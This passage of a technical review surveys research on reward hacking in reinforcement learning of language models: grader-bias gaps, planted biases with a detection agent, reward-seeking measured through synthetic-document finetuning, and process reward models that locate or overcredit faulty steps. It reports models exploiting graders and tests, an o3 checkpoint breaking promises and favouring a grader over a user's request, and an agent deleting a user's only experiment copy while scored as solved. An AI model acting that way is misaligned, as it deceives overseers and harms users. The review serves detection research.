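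These scores also suggest why the signal works. When shown the rubric, even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75, about twice the highest reference reward that training reached without the rubric. The policy already understood the criteria well enough to satisfy them, so its understanding served as an informal reference. The method should therefore be less reliable for a policy that misunderstands the rubric or has learned to fool the grader even while following the criteria.

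The gap also can't detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy's answers. The validation covers only rubric graders and Qwen2.5 policies, with one run per configuration, so it doesn't show that the gap works with reward models or answer keys. A peak is recognisable only after the curve has turned down, so a developer has to save earlier checkpoints to benefit from it.

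### Planting biases to test a detector

It is hard to test a warning sign when nobody knows exactly when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a known bias in the grader. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another looks for a chosen feature. The training reward is

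proxy reward = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. With the rubric judge as the reference, grader bias is simply half the share of answers that have the feature. The rubric judge may have biases of its own, but the planted one is known exactly.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions, and on each dataset tested bias toward four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid output format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to use blessings in the instruction-following task or the rigid format in the health task, perhaps because those features were too rare there for training to reinforce them.

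Wang and colleagues count exploitation as starting at the first step where both the bias and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common step. Exploitation started as early as step 68, for blessings in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. It started sooner when the feature was associated with good answers early in training. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start, so a late warning would have come after most of the change.

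A general benchmark might not have given a warning either. A policy trained on instruction following with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of that skill, while one trained without the bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the first policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share the preference that the policy learned to exploit.

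Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) looks for exploitation in the answers themselves. It is a language model with tools for reading the log and running calculations. The log contains each step's prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. RHDA compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and measures how often the shortcut appears. It then narrows down the step at which the shortcut began to spread. If no proposed shortcut passes these checks, RHDA stops without raising an alarm.

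The table compares it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that assess each step separately. Errors are distances from the reference onset.

| Detector | Runs missed, out of six | Average error in detected runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Code with four different models | 0 | 33–70 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 | 72 |
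| Step-by-step monitor that also sees the score | 3 | 100 |

Comparing answers over time seems to matter more than seeing the score. A blessing at the end of one health answer looks harmless. The problem shows only when almost every answer ends with one. Most of RHDA's error in its best configuration came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late. But the policy adopted the format so gradually that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets from step 301 to step 443.

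The policy exploited the grader in all six runs, so the comparison can't measure how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. It also tested only one planted bias at a time, and each was easy to name. The credit wrongly given in the medical rubrics, such as for meeting half of a compound criterion, leaves no distinctive phrase to count. RHDA also works backwards from a log in which the shortcut has already spread, so a developer running it during training would have less evidence.

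RHDA relies on a language model to judge which changes are suspicious, so it too uses an informal reference. Both versions in the table use Qwen3.5 models, as do the judges that supply the reward, so the detector may share the judges' errors.

### Whether the policy pursues the grader's approval

A policy can exploit a grader without representing that it is being graded. It might skip difficult tests because training happened to reinforce that habit. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about the grader and disregarded the request.

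Reward-seeking and grader bias are different quantities. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking policy behaves perfectly and the bias is zero. Its reward-seeking shows in its behaviour only if its information about the grader changes.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI change the model's information about the grader's preferences and observe the effect. They finetune the model on synthetic articles, memos and manuals that describe those preferences as established fact, because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They call the result a belief, although they measure behaviour.

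A single set of documents would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, it might start using them because it infers that users like them too. The method therefore sets the grader against another party and uses two copies of the model:

- Copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
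- Copy B learns the reverse.

The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in copy A minus the rate in copy B. It is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. When averaging over several tasks, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move. The documents describe only what each party rewards, not what AI models do, so that the model can't simply imitate a described behaviour.

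They applied this to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which took 36 finetuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included it. The other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of realistic programming exercises.

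The method also works with behaviour that matters more than style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. The documents describe a grader that rewards completion and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
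|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large effect therefore came from documents that described a grader rewarding honesty. A second evaluation, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but they proposed it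 after seeing the results. A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The size of a single gap is hard to interpret. If the documents about the grader are more persuasive than those about users, both copies will lean towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents in length, number and tone but can't rule out a difference in persuasiveness. Comparing checkpoints with the same documents helps, though later checkpoints might absorb or recall the documents better. The flat results for other pairings don't fully rule this out, because better recall would amplify an existing preference for the grader but leave an even balance between two other parties unchanged. The researchers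 tested this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

The fictional grader also has to match whatever representation of a grader the model has. A more capable model might learn to recognise false documents, as it can already recognise a test in the prompt. Reading the model's reasoning can't replace this method, because on evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

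Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* objects on conceptual grounds to focusing on reward alone, because training could equally produce a model that pursues reinforcement of each action, or one that aims to be deployed whatever its reward. Documents about a grader's taste in code might hardly affect a model that aims to be deployed, so a small grader gap doesn't show that the model pursues what its developers intended.

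## Using process reward models to find the step where bias enters

A developer who has found a suspicious checkpoint still has to find out what is wrong with its answers. The exploit may be a single step in a thirty-step answer that is otherwise sound. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole answer. With step scores for both the grader and the reference, the developer can see where their scores diverge.

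### Where step scores come from

People can label the steps directly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school mathematics problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counts as a major mistake if it states something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The steps before the first mistake count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The PRM is a language model trained to predict the label after each step.

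Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. They mainly chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They then had the PRM and an outcome reward model each pick the best of 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model's and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two models had different training data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment where both learned from the same solutions. Neither experiment trained a policy against the PRM, so they don't show whether its judgements would stay reliable if a policy learned to exploit its weaknesses.

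Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from sampled continuations. A language model completes a partial solution several times, and a program checks each final answer. The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If three of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because they raised the chance that one would reach the right answer from a wrong step by luck. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew.

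A model can also learn to score steps from final outcomes alone. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with its own training labels on only 77%. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. For some tasks, formal tools can also provide step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, uses the proof assistant Lean to label the steps of mathematical proofs.

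A human label records whether a step is correct, while a continuation label records how likely the answer is to score well from that step onward. If the final scores come from a biased grader, a step that starts an exploit gets a high continuation label. A process reward model trained on those labels would reward that step instead of identifying it as an error.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

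Uesato and colleagues showed in their experiments why the final score alone can fail to reveal a bad step. They compared training a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcing solutions that reached the right final answer with training it to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common final answer.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning, among right final answers |
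|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |

The models gave wrong final answers about equally often, but the first model reached right answers through faulty reasoning much more often. One of its solutions gave the correct final number but included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The low end of each range in brackets counts only errors that both raters reported, and the high end counts errors that at least one reported. The ranges overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

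If the grader checks only the final answer and the reference also requires sound reasoning, these figures give proxy rewards of 0.765 and 0.777. The reference rewards are 0.765 × 0.802 = 0.614 and 0.777 × 0.886 = 0.688. The grader's bias is therefore +0.15 for the first model and +0.09 for the second, though the proxy rewards differ by only about 0.01.

Newer models have the same problem. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A single score for the whole solution would reinforce the wrong steps in the first group and discourage the correct ones in the second.

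### Dividing an answer's bias among its steps

To trace bias to a step, the developer needs to know how the expected gap between grader and reference changes as the answer unfolds. Let h_k be the prompt together with the first k steps of an answer. Then h_0 is the prompt alone, and h_K is the finished answer. From h_k, a policy writes many continuations, and the grader and the reference score each completed answer. Define

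D(h_k) = E[V − R | h_k]

where the average runs over the continuations. Step k's share of the bias is the change in D across that step:

share_k = D(h_k) − D(h_(k−1))

When the shares are added up, every D except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

share_1 + … + share_K = D(h_K) − D(h_0)

A finished answer has nothing left to sample, so D(h_K) is its V − R. The shares therefore add up to the answer's bias minus the bias expected at the prompt.

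The definition follows *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which measures a step's progress as the change in the probability of a correct final answer. The derivation replaces that probability with the expected difference between two graders. The result follows from a standard definition, but no published study appears to have tested it as a way of locating grader bias.

Two recent papers define closely related quantities. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts the true reward from the proxy reward for each action. This requires a reward for every action, but a language model's grader often scores only the finished answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap for a whole policy and points out that it depends on the units and zero point of the proxy's scale. The step shares also depend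 on both.

In an invented example, an answer about a shop's yearly profit has four steps. The first two add up the sales and the costs. The third gives a figure "by the standard formula" instead of finishing the calculation, and the fourth is a long defence of that figure.

| Point in the answer | Expected grader score | Expected reference score | D | Share of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
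| Prompt only | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – |
| After step 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| After step 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| After step 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The finished answer has a bias of 1.00, of which 0.05 was expected at the prompt. Step 3 accounts for 0.72 of the remaining 0.95, because it raises the expected grader score by 0.30 and lowers the expected reference score by 0.42. The long defence in step 4 adds another 0.20.

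A PRM trained on the grader's scores would rate step 3 as the best in the answer. A PRM trained on the reference's scores would correctly mark it as a mistake, but it would also mark mistakes that the grader penalises. Suppose step 3 had been an ordinary arithmetic slip that lowered the grader's expected score from 0.60 to 0.10 and the reference's from 0.52 to 0.02. D would have stayed at 0.08 and the share would have been zero. The difference between the two scores identifies the mistakes that the grader overlooks or rewards. A negative share would mean the grader undervalues the step.

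### Which policy should continue the answer

The shares depend on which policy writes the continuations. If the trained policy writes them, D at the end equals D at the prompt when averaged over the policy's own answers, so the shares average to zero. They can therefore show only why one answer is more overrated than others to the same prompt, not why all of them are overrated. For example, if the policy pads every answer and the grader overrates each one by 1, D is already 1 at the prompt and every step has a share of zero.

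Continuations from the starting policy avoid this problem. D at the prompt is then the starting policy's bias on that prompt, while D at the end is still the bias of the trained policy's finished answer. Averaged over the trained policy's answers and the prompts, the shares of each answer add up to

B_t − B_0

which is the growth in bias since training began. The developer can then group steps by type, such as calculations, claims of authority and closing remarks, and see how much of the growth comes from each.

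The ability of the continuing policy also matters. Setlur and colleagues show that a very strong model can reach the right answer after good and bad steps alike, while a very weak one fails after both, so the success rate of either hardly changes with the quality of the step. They therefore recommend using a separate model whose success depends on the steps in question, which can be weaker than the policy being trained. In their experiments, rewarding progress measured this way made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using an outcome reward model. This supports using such a model to measure progress towards correct answers, but it doesn't test subtracting one grader from another.

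### Continuations and sampling error

For an answer with K steps, the developer samples n continuations from the prompt and from each of the first K − 1 partial answers. If V − R has standard deviation s across continuations, each estimate of D has a standard error of s/√n. A step's share is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is

s × √(2/n)

The last step's standard error is only s/√n because the finished answer's bias requires no sampling. The table uses s = 0.4, as in the earlier calculation of how many labels it takes to estimate bias.

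| Continuations per point | Total for a four-step answer | Standard error of a share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 512 | 0.05 |

*Math-Shepherd* uses eight continuations per point, which is enough to detect the jump of 0.72 at step 3. Distinguishing the change of 0.03 at step 2 from zero would take about 1,400 per point, so the method is better suited to finding large jumps than a bias that builds up gradually.

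The reference is usually the main expense because it must score every continuation. Tracing 1,000 four-step answers with eight continuations per point requires 32,000 reference scores. At the prices in the how-to study, that would cost about $69 with GPT 5 and $576,000 with three human raters per answer. It makes sense to trace only a few answers with an unusually large V − R.

In a long answer, a step can appear to introduce much of the bias by chance. With 30 steps and a standard error of 0.20, the largest estimated share would average about 0.4 even if no step had any effect. After choosing a step, the developer should therefore estimate its share again from new continuations. Measuring D at every fifth step, then at the remaining steps in the interval where D rises most, takes fewer measurements but can miss a rise that is reversed within the same interval.

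Most steps may have no effect. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step by the change in average accuracy from before the step to after it, and reports that this change is zero at most positions. The paper treats this as an obstacle because a policy learns little from steps with zero reward. When tracing bias, having so many zeros would make the few important steps easier to find.

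### Finding the first mistake in agent runs

The closest practical evidence is about finding ordinary mistakes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a rule much like the step shares. It learns a reward for each token from expert solutions, then places the first error at the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. The test solutions contained deliberately inserted errors at known locations.

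The first mistake is harder to locate in real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated a terminal or analysed biological data. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution. Their agreement on where the first mistake occurred had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

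Six general-purpose models were much worse at finding the same step. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on terminal runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better. A developer still shouldn't assume that a strong judge can identify the responsible step in a long run.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled steps, and it located first mistakes more accurately than any of the six judges. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. These gains show that Scout can select good runs, which doesn't require finding the exact step where a bad run went wrong.

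The first mistake is also not necessarily the step that adds the most grader bias. Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of runs, and a mistake that lowers the grader's score as much as the reference's adds no bias. The bias is clearest in runs that the automatic check accepted despite serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the check scored the run as solved. If the reference gives zero to any run that destroys data, its expected score falls to zero at the deletion while the grader's stays high, so most of the bias enters at that step.

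Continuations are also harder to sample for agents than for mathematical solutions. The terminal runs averaged 33 steps, so sampling eight continuations from each step would take an average of 264 further runs per original run. Each would have to start from an exact copy of the files and programs as they were at that step. Some actions, such as sending a message to a person, can't be replayed.

### Learning the location from outcomes

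One way to avoid so many continuations is to train a PRM that infers the responsible step from a single label per answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this for reasoning errors in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They assume that a solution is correct only if every step is correct.

After each step t, their model predicts p_t, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these predictions into one probability for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome. Taking the largest prediction seems natural, but it failed in their preliminary tests. The last prediction is made with the whole solution in view, so the model learned to make only that one useful. They use a weighted average instead:

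p = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t / α)

A small α gives nearly all the weight to the largest prediction, which marks the step that looks most faulty, and a large α weights all the steps equally. For predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.40, the maximum is 0.90, and the weighted average at α = 0.5 is 0.67. Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, only the true step labels minimise the expected loss, provided that correct partial solutions aren't too overrepresented in wrong answers. They also report that the method finds errors more accurately than earlier PRMs trained on outcomes.

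A developer could try the same approach with a different label: whether the grader overrated the answer. That would need only one reference score per answer. But the method assumes that an error, once made, stays in the solution. This assumption fits bias less well, because a model can make an unsupported claim and retract it later in the same answer, which then ends up with no bias.

Outcome labels can also be wrong, as Uesato's results showed. Jia and colleagues label solutions by final-answer correctness in most of their experiments, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning trains the PRM to score every step as sound. This builds the final-answer check's bias into the step scores.

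Their main criticism of continuation labels applies directly to D. A continuation label depends on what the policy does after the step, so it can change even when the quality of the step stays the same.

### Step scores already present in GRPO

GRPO produces some continuations without extra sampling, because some answers in a group begin with the same words. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2026), Sullivan and Koller prove that its update is equivalent to giving each shared opening the average reward of the answers that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Each answer still contributes a single advantage to all its tokens, but the contributions from different answers add up on a shared opening.

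The same groups can also give rough estimates of D if the reference scores them. Suppose four of eight answers begin with the same sentence and their values of V − R are 1, 1, 1 and 0, while the other four answers have no bias. D is 0.375 for the prompt and 0.75 after the shared sentence, so the sentence's share is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. Four answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the developer can pool openings of the same type across many prompts.

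Sullivan and Koller examined the groups of answers that two small models produced while training on mathematics problems, and found that answers in a group very often had the same opening. The overlap has to be exact, so once an answer differs from all the others by a single token, the only score available for the rest of it is its own. An exploit that appears late in a long answer will usually fall in that part. All the answers come from the current policy, so the estimates also miss exploits that every answer contains.

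### Following the grader's own reasoning

A language-model judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so we can also ask which step of that reasoning led to the wrong score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answer this in *EDIT* for a model that marks students' exam answers.

After each step of the marking, they append the words that normally introduce the final mark and read the probability that the model gives to each possible mark. The average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities, is the mark the model currently expects to give, m_k. With m* for the correct mark, the error after step k is |m_k − m*|, and the change across a step is

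change_k = |m_(k−1) − m*| − |m_k − m*|

A negative change means the step moved the model away from the correct mark. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 4, and the expected mark is 2.8 before the reasoning begins, then 3.0, 3.3, 2.1 and 2.0 after successive steps. The changes are +0.2, +0.3, −1.2 and −0.1. At the third step, the grader might have rejected a correct phrase because its wording differed from the mark scheme's.

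This takes much less compute than tracing the policy's steps. The student's answer is already complete, so its correct mark is fixed and each reading of the grader takes a single prediction instead of a set of continuations. The signed difference m_k − m* is more useful for studying bias than its absolute value, because it shows whether a step made the grader more lenient or more severe. The signed changes in m_k add up to the final mark minus the mark expected before any reasoning.

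Wu and colleagues also check whether a step depends on the evidence. They hide the mark scheme or the student's answer and measure how much this lowers the probability that the model writes the same step. If the probability barely changes, the step probably depended little on the hidden text.

They then have the model rewrite the worst steps and keep a rewrite if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct mark. They train the model on the repaired reasoning, then with GRPO, adding a penalty for large departures from the correct mark along the way. On unseen questions from a Chinese exam benchmark, agreement with the correct marks, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, rose from 0.727 to 0.794. Ordinary GRPO on the final marks lowered it to 0.689. The benchmark has only 37 test questions, but the improvement over the untrained model was statistically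 significant when all the questions were pooled.

The full procedure includes a checklist written with knowledge of the correct mark, so we can't credit all of the improvement to finding the right step. But Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the internal signals, based on tests that removed or replaced parts of the method.

The reading shows the mark the model would give if it had to stop at that point, which may differ from the average mark it would give after further reasoning. It also requires access to the grader's token probabilities, which a commercial judge may not provide. And a grader may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning. In that case m_0 is already too high and later steps only justify it, so no single step is responsible. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that written reasoning need not represent how a model reaches its conclusion.

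### When an early step takes the blame

A large share means that the step made an overrated answer more likely. It doesn't prove that the grader misjudged that step, because the exploit may come much later.

Suppose a trained policy begins half of its answers with "Let me explain this fully". It pads 80% of those answers and 10% of the rest. The grader overrates padded answers by 1 and scores the others correctly, and the phrase itself has no effect on the score. If the trained policy writes the continuations, D is 0.45 at the prompt and 0.80 after the phrase, so the phrase gets a share of 0.35 and the padding that follows gets only 0.20. If the starting policy writes the continuations instead, and pads 2% of them with or without the phrase, the phrase gets a share of zero and the padding gets 0.98.

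Both results are correct. The shares computed with the trained policy show which steps lead it into padding. Those computed with the starting policy come closer to showing which steps the grader overrates, although the phrase would still appear to be a source of bias if the starting policy also tended to pad after it.

A more direct test is to edit the finished answer. The developer deletes the phrase, leaves the padding in place, and has the grader and the reference score the result. If V − R doesn't change, the phrase isn't causing the grader's error. This test needs no continuations, but it works only when the rest of the answer still makes sense without the deleted step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of attribution methods for agents, likewise distinguishes step scores based on proxy signals from tests that intervene on the run.

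In agents, an early step can be part of the exploit. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) deletes each action from the record of a run and measures how an exploit detector's score changes. In runs with exploits, about 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run, where agents typically inspected the tests or the checking program before exploiting them. These figures show which actions the detector relies on, but not what the agent would have done without them, because the actions are deleted only from the record.

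Reading the tests is also a normal part of fixing software. If a developer penalised that step because of its large share, the policy might stop reading the tests even in runs where it would not have exploited them. Before changing the reward, the developer should compare runs in which the agent read the tests and solved the task honestly with runs in which it read the tests and exploited them. If both are common, the developer should apply the correction at the later step where the runs diverge.

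## When the process reward model is itself biased

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned grader, so it can overrate some steps just as an outcome reward model overrates some answers. If a developer uses the PRM only to locate faulty steps, and not in training, its errors lead to a wrong diagnosis. If its scores are part of the reward, the policy learns to produce the steps the PRM overrates.

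### High scores for plausible wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compared several PRMs, and GPT-4o used as a PRM, on PRMBench, a test with labelled reasoning steps.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
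| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

A process reward model's false-positive rate is the share of wrong steps it accepts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues call the tendency to accept wrong steps "overcredit bias" and describe it as general, although GenPRM errs the other way, rejecting nearly half of the correct steps.

They attribute the bias to the training data and the way PRMs learn from it. In the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, so a PRM does best by predicting "correct" when a step is unclear. Standard training also fits each label separately and never compares a right and a wrong step at the same point in a solution.

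Their remedy, PRISM, trains on such comparisons. Each pair has a good and a bad next step after the same opening, and the PRM learns to minimise

−log σ(score of good step − score of bad step)

where σ is the logistic function. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To make more, they used a later step from the same solution as the bad next step, such as stating the roots of a quadratic equation before doing the algebra. No new human labels were necessary.

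Starting from the Qwen model, PRISM cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.6% to 12.7%. On a second test, ProcessBench, the F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on school mathematics and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

The evidence that label imbalance is the main cause is weak. The pairs contain as many wrong steps as correct ones, yet ordinary training on them lowered the false-positive rate only to 67.3%, compared with 61.8% for paired training on the same data. Perhaps a short period of extra training can't undo what the PRM had already learned.

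Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues accept the extra rejections because they consider false positives much more harmful. Suppose a grader passes or fails whole answers, and best-of-n sampling picks one that passed. If a share p of answers is correct, and the grader passes wrong answers at rate a and fails correct ones at rate b, accuracy approaches

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

as n grows. With a = 0 the limit is 1 whatever b is, so false rejections only slow the search. But no PRM in the table has a = 0, and then a higher b lowers the limit too. With p = 0.3, and the step error rates standing in for answer error rates, PRISM raises the limit from 0.37 to 0.44. It would have reached 0.48 if the grader had rejected no correct answers.

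### How overcrediting hides the faulty step

Dividing an answer's bias among its steps requires reference scores for many continuations, so a developer may want to use a PRM's score instead. Suppose that, in the earlier example about a shop's profit, the PRM's score matches the reference score after every step except step 3, where it gives 0.80 instead of 0.10 because the unsupported figure sounds authoritative.

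| Step | Correct share of the bias | Share calculated with the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds up sales | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2. Adds up costs | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3. Gives an unsupported figure | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 4. Defends the figure | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Both columns add up to 0.95, so the total does not reveal the error. A developer who trusted the last column would penalise long defences, and the policy could keep inventing figures without defending them.

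If the PRM overrates the expected reference score by e_k after step k, that step's share falls by e_k − e_(k−1). Equal leniency after every step therefore cancels out until the last step, where the real reference score replaces the PRM's estimate. The harm comes from leniency specific to wrong steps. Before acting on a large share, the developer should use the real reference to score continuations from several points before that step, since the error may have entered earlier.

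Some developers may just look for steps that the PRM rejects. In a 30-step answer with one wrong step, the Qwen model at its PRMBench error rates would flag the wrong step 31% of the time and about 1.3 correct steps on average. After PRISM training, these figures would rise to 53% and 3.7. The developer would find the wrong step more often, but only about one flag in eight would be right, down from nearly one in five. PRISM also trains the PRM to reject true statements that come too early, so a low score need not mean that the step is false.

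### A reward for gathering evidence

Using a PRM as part of the reward can go wrong even when its scores for individual steps are reasonable. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers with software tools. The separate tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The last task, Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

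An outcome grader scored the finished edit. A different language model acted as the PRM and scored every turn −1, 0 or 1, averaged over three votes. The advantage of each turn was

outcome advantage + λ × (turn score − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation cover turns at the same position in other attempts at the task as well as this one. With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising after update 30 of 50 while the outcome reward fell. The policy kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after training on outcomes alone.

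| Training | Average score on the three shorter tasks | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed at 0.5 | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Process weight faded to zero | 0.568 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

(The 0.41 follows from the paper's overall score.)

The scoring rules could explain this. Steps that found new, relevant information scored 1, routine file operations scored 0, and a valid output file did not earn credit by itself. Suppose that at turn 40, seven of eight attempts inspect another clip and score 1, while the eighth writes out its result and scores 0. The eighth gets a process advantage of −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting, so training discourages finishing at that turn unless the outcome advantage is large enough to offset this. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this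 mechanism, but they suggest that the policy overused behaviour that had helped at first.

In the last run, they kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then faded it:

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (update − 20)/10]³

The weight was 0.0625 at update 25 and zero from update 30. On the three shorter tasks, the final score was about the same as with outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559). On Fine Cut, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone.

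Fine Cut may benefit more because its attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward doesn't distinguish. The process judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns in Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, whereas in the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones. The case for fading is preliminary because each method had one training run, and Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after seeing the fixed-weight curves.

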